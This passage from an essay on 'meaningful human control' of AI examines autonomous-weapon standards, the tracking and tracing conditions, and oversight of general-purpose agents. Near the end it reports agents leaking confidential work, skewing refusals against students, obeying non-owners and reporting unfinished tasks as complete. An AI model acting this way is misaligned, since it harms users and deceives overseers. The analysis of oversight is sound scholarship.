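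None of this shows that the Delft account influenced the talks. The Red Cross reached a similar position from the law itself, so lawyers can reach it without Fischer and Ravizza's theory. The Red Cross delegate argued that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but does require the weapon's users to anticipate, direct and limit its effects.

### Rival standards for weapons

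In 2021, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso, who has also written with both Delft authors, and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed a model that looks much more like a treaty. They give human control three functions. It should provide a human fail-safe when the weapon is about to attack civilians by mistake, secure the conditions for holding someone criminally responsible, and ensure that only moral agents take decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property in war.

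The amount of human control needed depends on the weapon and its use, so Amoroso and Tamburrini set out several levels. At the highest, a human deliberates about each target before starting an attack. At a lower level, a human approves a target the machine has selected, and below that the human has only a short time to veto it. They would apply the stricter levels by default, because nobody can be sure how an autonomous weapon will behave. States could make exceptions only through an international agreement that lists them.

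A government could apply this model more easily than the tracking condition, since an inspector can check whether a human has to approve each target. But a place on the ladder gives little information about the quality of the approval. The person pressing Article 36's fire button would count as approving every target, despite knowing nothing about any of them. The second job the model gives human control has the same purpose as tracing. The third conflicts with the Delft account, which does not require a human to decide on each attack as long as the weapon tracks the right reasons. Someone who thinks it degrading for a machine to select a human target would still object even if the machine selected well.

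The United States has objected to "control" as a standard since long before the final session in Geneva. American military policy requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the US government argued that the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. An operator can use a manually steered weapon badly, and a guided weapon may hit the intended target more often even though it leaves less to the operator.

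The American objection is to hands-on control, so it doesn't count against the tracking condition. The two are similar in that both concern whether the machine does what people want, but they differ over which wants count. A weapon that carries out a careless commander's intention exactly satisfies the American test, but it may fail to respond to the moral reasons that the commander ignored. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the United States also opposes new binding rules of any kind, on the grounds that existing law is enough. A government could hold that view about treaties while accepting the tracking and tracing conditions as good engineering practice.

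The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues that some weapons may be used without a human in the loop. Singapore's delegate in Geneva made a related point about air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, too fast for a human to intervene meaningfully. If Wood is right, Amoroso and Tamburrini's default needs generous exceptions, but the two Delft conditions can stay as they are. The conditions also help distinguish between weapons. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles over open sea has few moral reasons to respond to, and its crew can learn how it fails. An armed drone that searches a town for people to attack has far more moral reasons to respond to and can go wrong in far more ways.

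### The programmers and the commanders

All these proposals have to deal with the fact that no single person builds, buys, deploys and fires a modern weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which a weapon's programmers know its limits well but do not see themselves as responsible for what it does in battle, while the commanders who deploy it fully accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. If the weapon then mistook civilians for fighters and killed them, nobody in either group would have both known that this could happen and accepted responsibility for it.

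As a whole, the organisation knew the weapon's limits and accepted responsibility, which is everything the tracing condition requires. The weapon would pass if one group could supply the knowledge and another the sense of responsibility. The 2018 paper therefore requires both in the same person, so the weapon fails.

The verdict is less secure than it looks, because the condition requires only that someone be "in a position to understand" both things. Programmers who could easily have seen that others would blame them may satisfy it even if they never did, and commanders who could have asked about the weapon's error rate but didn't bother may satisfy it too. On this generous reading, tracing often succeeds in the case that was meant to show it failing. On a strict reading, which asks what people actually understood, an organisation could avoid meeting the condition by keeping its staff ignorant,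 though it would then have to admit that nobody controlled its weapon. The reading that fits the paper's argument falls between these two and requires the organisation to have given at least one person the information, time and role that make it reasonable to expect both kinds of understanding.

Whether that is realistic in a large organisation depends on how much the person has to understand. The 2018 paper lets a pilot rely on mechanics and inspectors, so the condition cannot require expertise in everything. No commander can read all of a weapon's code, and few programmers could. A commander might need to know how often the weapon mistakes civilians for fighters in the kind of place where the mission will happen, which conditions make such mistakes more likely, and how quickly someone can stop the weapon. One person can learn this about one weapon, if the programmers pass it on honestly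 and in terms a commander can use.

A network of weapons is a harder case. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes networks in which one sensor spots a possible target, another component confirms it and a third attacks, with roles that change according to circumstances. People may not know in advance which combination of components will make up the weapon. If the tracing condition requires someone to understand the capabilities of that combination, the network's operators might have to restrict it to combinations they had tested. Critics may see this as proof that the condition is unrealistic, but it could equally be a good reason not to field the network.

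The requirement can also be too weak. A junior engineer who understands the weapon and her own responsibility satisfies the tracing condition for the entire army, even if no one would listen to her. For this reason, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues made a useful addition when they demanded that responsibility should not exceed authority. Finding one responsible person also does not settle how much blame belongs to everyone else who contributed.

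Berenice Boutin and Taylor Woodcock, of the DILEMA project in The Hague, which studies how to build law and ethics into military AI, argued more generally that meaningful human control remains too vague to put into practice easily. They want people to exercise it throughout a system's life, from design to use. This suits an organisation in which many people share control, but it makes it harder to find the single person whom the tracing condition requires, since the designers may have changed jobs by the time the weapon is in use.

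### Design, training and oversight

Design and training can repair the split between programmers and commanders, although each group needs something different. Commanders need to understand the weapon, so designers can build displays that show when it is outside the conditions in which its makers tested it, or have it refuse to attack there. The December 2025 draft also addressed commanders' needs and called for understandable interfaces and training in the weapon's capabilities and limitations.

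The programmers already have the knowledge, and a better display will not make them feel responsible. For driverless cars, Bonnefon and colleagues recommend a shared map of everyone's obligations, but add that people who know their obligations may still be unable or unwilling to meet them. They therefore want a culture of responsibility like aviation's safety culture. This is sensible, but a culture is harder to write into law than a training course. Article 14 concentrates on the people who oversee a system in use, and would do little to change the attitude of the programmers in the 2018 case.

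Ilse Verdiesen, a Dutch army officer and researcher, worked with Santoni de Sio and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum on a framework for "comprehensive human oversight" of autonomous weapons. It combines technical controls on the machine, controls on how people and machines work together, and governance by institutions, all applied before, during and after deployment. They treat accountability as an obligation to explain one's conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can question it. Bonnefon and colleagues define accountability for driverless cars in nearly the same way. The framework is the closest link between Santoni de Sio's work and military practice, though it is academic research, not military doctrine.

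In a later study of military surveillance drones, Verdiesen, Andrea Aler Tubella and Dignum turned broad values into requirements that people can check before and after a flight. An operator might have to show beforehand that a route avoids a protected area, and someone would later compare the route with the flight record. The method does not depend on knowing how the drone works inside or on the operator's technical skill. This makes it practical for a large organisation, but also means that a drone could pass every check without anyone understanding it as the tracing condition requires.

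This kind of oversight could still help in the case of the programmers and commanders if the forum met before the weapon was used. The programmers would have to explain the weapon's known failures to the officer approving its use, who would have to sign for the decision. The officer would then have both kinds of understanding, and the programmers would know that someone expects them to answer for what they know. A forum that met only after an attack would find the same split between knowledge and responsibility, but too late to save the people killed.

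## Which reasons count, and what changes with general-purpose models

An officer who signs for a weapon accepts responsibility for it, but signing does not determine how much control she needs or whose reasons the weapon should respond to. Many critics think the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague to help answer either question.

### A vague phrase and a less vague theory

The philosopher Scott Robbins examines each word of "meaningful human control". "Meaningful" might describe the people in control, as when a hospital lets only trained staff overrule software that reads X-rays. It might instead describe the control itself, or the decisions people want to keep for themselves, such as what counts as beautiful. The human might be a designer, an operator, a government or the person the machine decides about. Any of them might control the training data, the inputs, the outputs, or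 whether anyone uses the machine at all. Robbins also gives an example of control that isn't meaningful. Eyal Weizman, who investigates war crimes, lost his American visa waiver after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. The analyst on the case did not know why the algorithm had flagged him, and would have needed 15 years of his travel history to judge whether it was right.

Robbins classifies Santoni de Sio's account under one narrow meaning of human control, a human style of control. He reads the tracking condition as requiring the machine itself to decide in line with human moral reasons, and notes that it could do so without a human taking part in any particular decision. This would make the account a branch of machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that reason morally. Critics of machine ethics object that a machine cannot value anything and so cannot act for a moral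 reason.

The 2018 text does not support this reading. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators and their interfaces as part of the system that must respond to reasons. Robbins also discusses only the tracking condition. A machine that reasoned flawlessly about morality would still fail the other condition, tracing, if nobody understood it or expected to answer for it. He is right that the account does not require a human to take part in each decision, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intended that.

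The philosopher Jovana Davidovic complains that people call for human control without stating its purpose. She lists five purposes: safety, responsibility, dignity, the consent of those affected, and trust in institutions. Each may require human involvement at a different point. For safety, a human should be involved wherever tests show that this prevents the most mistakes. Dignity may require a human to make the final decision before a killing. A prisoner whose parole depends on a risk score needs enough information to challenge the score, while an institution that only wants public trust might need only the appearance of control.

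Santoni de Sio's account is explicitly about responsibility, so vagueness is a weaker objection to it than to the phrase "meaningful human control". Davidovic suggests that even an arbitrary assignment of control might be enough for responsibility if it is clear, but Santoni de Sio's tracing condition rules that out. An account built around responsibility can still serve other purposes badly, and neither the tracking nor the tracing condition gives the prisoner a way to challenge the score. The account is also vague about which reasons count as "relevant reasons".

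### Motivating and normative reasons

Veluwenkamp (2022), a philosopher at Delft, found an ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is a consideration that a person acts on. A normative reason is one that actually counts for or against acting. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. She has a motivating reason, but if the day stays dry she has no normative reason to carry the umbrella. Both proximal and distal reasons can be either motivating or normative.

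Several people who developed the account, including Santoni de Sio, had written as though a system should track people's intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory has to explain why an addict with irresistible cravings is not responsible for taking drugs. The addict responds to her motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will provide it, but she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. The theory, and any account of control that relies on it, must therefore concern normative reasons. The difference matters to engineers because hospital software that tracked only a doctor's intentions would help her carry out a mistaken prescription, while software that tracked normative reasons would query it.

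This reading leads to a harder problem. A man's reason to visit his mother is agent-relative if it depends on her being *his* mother. If his only reason is that the visit would create some happiness, it is agent-neutral, and he would have just as much reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it equally. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp argues that the account cannot accommodate this view:

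1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in determining who that is.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.

It follows that the account is incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

Veluwenkamp supports the opening premise with the example of a weapon that always minimises casualties. It might save lives, but knowing this would not help anyone find the person responsible for an unjust death. For the next premise, he cites the account's supporters, such as Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who wrote that identifying whose reasons a system tracks helps to determine who controls it. A self-driving car that brakes for a pedestrian illustrates the last premise. If the danger to the pedestrian gives the operator,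 the designer and everybody else the same reason to brake, nobody can tell from the car's response which of them is in control.

Veluwenkamp offers supporters of the account three possible responses. They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would commit them to rejecting many versions of consequentialism. They could let systems track motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would then need a new justification for the account. Or they could use only tracing, not tracking, to find the responsible person.

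He prefers to leave it to tracing, which would require little change to the 2018 account. That account already lets a system track the reasons of legislators, and nobody thinks a legislator is to blame for a crash because the car was obeying her speed limit. Later work that uses tracking to find out who is in control would have to change more.

### The unlawful attack

A case from the 2018 paper shows how the two readings of "reasons" differ. A commander knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict, but she uses it for an unlawful attack and gains the military advantage she wanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons, even though they are wrong, and to the features of the battlefield that matter to her plan. It also satisfies the tracing condition, and she is clearly culpable.

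If tracking concerns motivating reasons, this verdict follows easily. If it concerns normative reasons, the weapon seems to fail the tracking condition, since the presence of civilians is a very strong reason to hold fire and the weapon can't respond to it. Because tracking is necessary for the kind of control that keeps people responsible, the commander could then escape responsibility by choosing a weapon too crude to tell civilians from soldiers, which is absurd.

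A defender of normative reasons can avoid this result by treating the commander and the weapon as one mechanism, which the account's broad use of that term allows. Fischer and Ravizza require that a person's way of deciding be *able* to respond to good reasons, not that it always does. The commander could have recognised the reasons against the attack and decided not to launch the weapon. If a school bus drives into the target area after the launch, nobody may be able to make the weapon respond, but her responsibility traces back to the launch, just as the drunk driver's responsibility traces back to the drinking.

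But if this solution requires only that a competent person can decide not to use a tool, almost any tool will pass, and engineers will learn nothing about how to build a better one. Judging the weapon alone gives them a definite fault to correct but misjudges the commander. The account probably needs to test the weapon alone when the question is about design, and the commander and weapon together when it is about responsibility.

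### When reasons leave the choice open

Even if a system should track normative reasons, those reasons may not favour any single option. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career may be better than the other, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and for many people it would not. More information may not settle it either.

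Kozlovski, who is also at Delft, thinks such cases are common and that nobody working on the account has dealt with them. An officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages could reasonably either negotiate or punish the ringleaders. A programmer could assign every consideration a number and have software calculate the best response, but the precision would be made up. Restricting the software to normative reasons does not help, because those are the reasons that leave the choice open. A moral operational design domain, the written statement of what a system ought to do and where, only narrows the options. Kozlovski also objects that the scale of proximal and distal reasons would need a unit of measurement that may not exist. That objection goes too far, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rule only needs the reasons to be in order, though even an order would force a single answer where the reasons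 allow several.

The tracking condition can survive this objection. Software that picks one of several reasonable responses still tracks the officer's reasons if it would drop that response once those reasons ruled it out. A problem arises when the same software makes the same kind of choice thousands of times. If many employers used one program to choose between equally suitable candidates, a slight, unintended bias could keep the same sort of person from getting a job with any of them.

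On tracing, Kozlovski uses a hiring case that Kevin Baum and three co-authors devised in 2022. Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects an applicant called April because his software recommends it. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, Herbert has good reason to trust it, and it does not show its reasoning. Kozlovski argues that Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination in any of three senses. He is not to blame, because he was in no position to know about it. He cannot explain or justify it, so he does little more than pass on the software's recommendation. Finally, the discrimination does not express his values.

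Software that gave its reasons might expose the bias. But suppose the company removes the bias, and April and the successful candidate, Abigail, have different strengths. The software might truthfully report that it chose Abigail for her experience. Herbert still could not tell April why Abigail's experience outweighed April's own strengths. Kozlovski makes the same point about a doctor who has to explain why one patient received an organ and another did not. Naming a factor in the first patient's favour is not enough when other factors favoured the second.

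Designers could have the software detect such cases and pass them to a person, though the software would be of little use if these cases are common. They could also choose a more precise standard, somewhat arbitrarily, or borrow from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks people can create a new reason for an option by committing to it. Kozlovski leaves the choice among these remedies to later research.

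The 2018 paper contains a simpler answer for tracing. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter knows that the result is random and has to accept that others will hold them to account for it. The coin doesn't respond to reasons, but the decision to toss it is still the person's. Similarly, a doctor could answer for an open choice if her hospital had deliberately adopted a rule for such cases and she understood it. Santoni de Sio has written that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

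Supporters can add that the account leaves the reasons open on purpose. A care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop, so one list of reasons could not serve both. Kozlovski agrees that using "reasons" broadly, to cover goals, norms and values, lets the account fit many settings. This is a good reply as long as somebody knows the setting and can specify the reasons before the machine starts work.

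### Models without a fixed use

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, describe general-purpose models that work with text, images and code, adapt to many tasks and take instructions in ordinary language, but are hard to predict and interpret. The same model might draft letters for a hospital and eviction notices for a landlord. A carmaker can list the reasons that matter on a motorway, but the model's developer cannot do this for every use because customers have not thought of all the uses yet. Tsamados and colleagues criticise the moral operational design domain on similar grounds, since it works only as far as people can specify the conditions in advance.

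Tracing is also harder with general-purpose models. The developer may know roughly what the model can do but not how a customer will use it, while the customer knows the use but not where the model is likely to fail. This resembles the gap between the programmers and the commanders, but an army can bring those two groups together, and a developer can't meet with millions of customers. What customers learn about the model also goes out of date when the developer updates it.

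Narrowing the use solves much of the problem. A hospital that uses the model only for discharge letters can list the relevant reasons, test the model on past cases and put a doctor who knows the results in charge. The objection is strongest when the customer also wants to leave the use open, which is the attraction of AI agents.

Agents add another difficulty, because their actions can each look reasonable but together form a pattern the user would object to. Baum and colleagues illustrated this in September 2026 with an agent that works as a secretary. The head of a research group has it sort her messages, draft replies, arrange meetings and turn down unimportant requests, dozens of items an hour. Each time it declines a meeting it has a good reason, such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision.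 The agent also sends an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who asked for it, then does much the same half a dozen times, until confidential work is circulating widely. She would object to both patterns, but if she approved every step, she might as well do the work herself, and if she only checked the totals, she would find out after the harm was done.

### An agenda written in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It would state what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She might write that supervising students takes priority over talking to journalists, and that the agent must ask before sending out unpublished work. Training would make the agent responsive to the agenda, and technical limits inside and outside the agent would restrain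 it where training failed. The considerations would be reasons that allow exceptions, not fixed rules. For example, the agent may normally turn down journalists, but not one who turns out to be an old collaborator.

Robbins's proposed reading becomes more plausible here. Engineers can give a car its own lane, but they cannot protect everyone an AI secretary might write to in the same way, so the agent has to notice for itself that a request is sensitive. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models did well on tidy ethical cases but struggled to separate morally relevant details from irrelevant ones, though newer models may do better.

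They also use the agenda to answer Veluwenkamp. They agree that a system should track normative reasons, but point out that the reasons on the agenda apply to this woman because of her roles. She must look after these students because she supervises them, and she must keep manuscripts confidential because she belongs to this institution. Even if everyone ultimately has the same reason to respect confidentiality, it is on the agenda because of her position. The reasons are therefore agent-relative, and tracking them can show that she is responsible.

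This works for the secretary, and Baum and colleagues accept that it restricts the account to cases where someone occupies such a role. But the role seems to do more than tracking does to identify who is responsible. If two professors supervised the same student, an agent that gave the student priority would be tracking a reason they shared, and we would need to know who had set up the agent to know who should answer for it. That is close to Veluwenkamp's preferred solution, in which something other than tracking identifies the responsible person.

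After each run, the group leader reviews what the agent did and revises the agenda. She may discover a priority she had never written down, such as putting students first, or find that she wants manuscripts kept more confidential than her institution requires. She will also find cases where the agenda did not specify which consideration should prevail. Sometimes she will know the answer immediately, and sometimes she will be unsure. The review lets her handle Kozlovski's open choices by committing to an answer for the next run, but this comes too late for anyone the agent has already turned away.

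If harm occurs despite a careful agenda and careful reviews, Baum and colleagues hold that the group leader still owes the people affected an explanation. This "strict moral answerability" does not depend on fault, because she had the chance to take precautions even if she could not have foreseen the particular harm. A neglected student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent weighed. The group leader is to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If the agent failed to follow a reasonable agenda, its provider must answer too, and neither party's responsibility reduces the other's.

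This ensures that somebody has to answer, but the tracing condition also requires somebody to understand what the agent can do, and a duty to explain does not provide that understanding. Baum and colleagues partly address this gap by insisting that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent that people cannot properly oversee. They doubt that present agents meet this standard. In one study they cite, testers attacked live agents and recorded eleven kinds of failure, including obeying people who did not own them and reporting unfinished tasks as complete.

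They also consider several objections. An agenda and a file of reviews can create an illusion of control, in which everyone fills in forms but the agent behaves as before. They say the proposal makes this pretence easier to detect but does not prevent it. Luck is also a problem, because a conscientious person may happen not to anticipate the case that matters. They reply that luck can affect whether she deserves blame but not whether she owes an answer. The reviews take time and attention that employers may not provide, and the people affected need recognised standing and resources to challenge what the agent did.

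Their answer leaves out agents that negotiate with one another, agents overseen by several people together, and agents overseen by an institution rather than a person. These omissions are large because many people will usually share control of the agents that a hospital or an army deploys, as they do with other machines, and the tracing condition was already hardest to apply to shared control.

### Control as collaboration

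Tsamados and colleagues also think that supervision is failing, but they want people to work alongside the machine during the task. They concentrate on defence, where supervisors have often lost track of what automated systems were doing. For example, operators of the American Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly forces, commonly lost track of the aircraft they were supposed to be following. People also come to trust a machine that has worked well for a long time, and a fixed division of tasks breaks down when circumstances change. General-purpose models take instructions in conversation, so people and machines can adjust who does what as they go. Tsamados and colleagues conclude that control is better understood as the joint work of people and machines than as the work of a human supervisor alone.

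Collaboration suits an intelligence analyst who questions a model about a set of reports. It would not suit the group leader, who hired a secretary so that she could stop reading her messages. An agenda with regular reviews makes more sense for her. The two proposals can be combined, since the agenda specifies when the agent must involve her again.

The larger difference concerns Davidovic's question about what control is for. Tsamados and colleagues define control as making sure that a system performs well and is safe, ethical and lawful while in use. A team of people and machines could achieve all of this without any of its human members realising that they would have to answer for any failure, and the tracing condition would then not be met.
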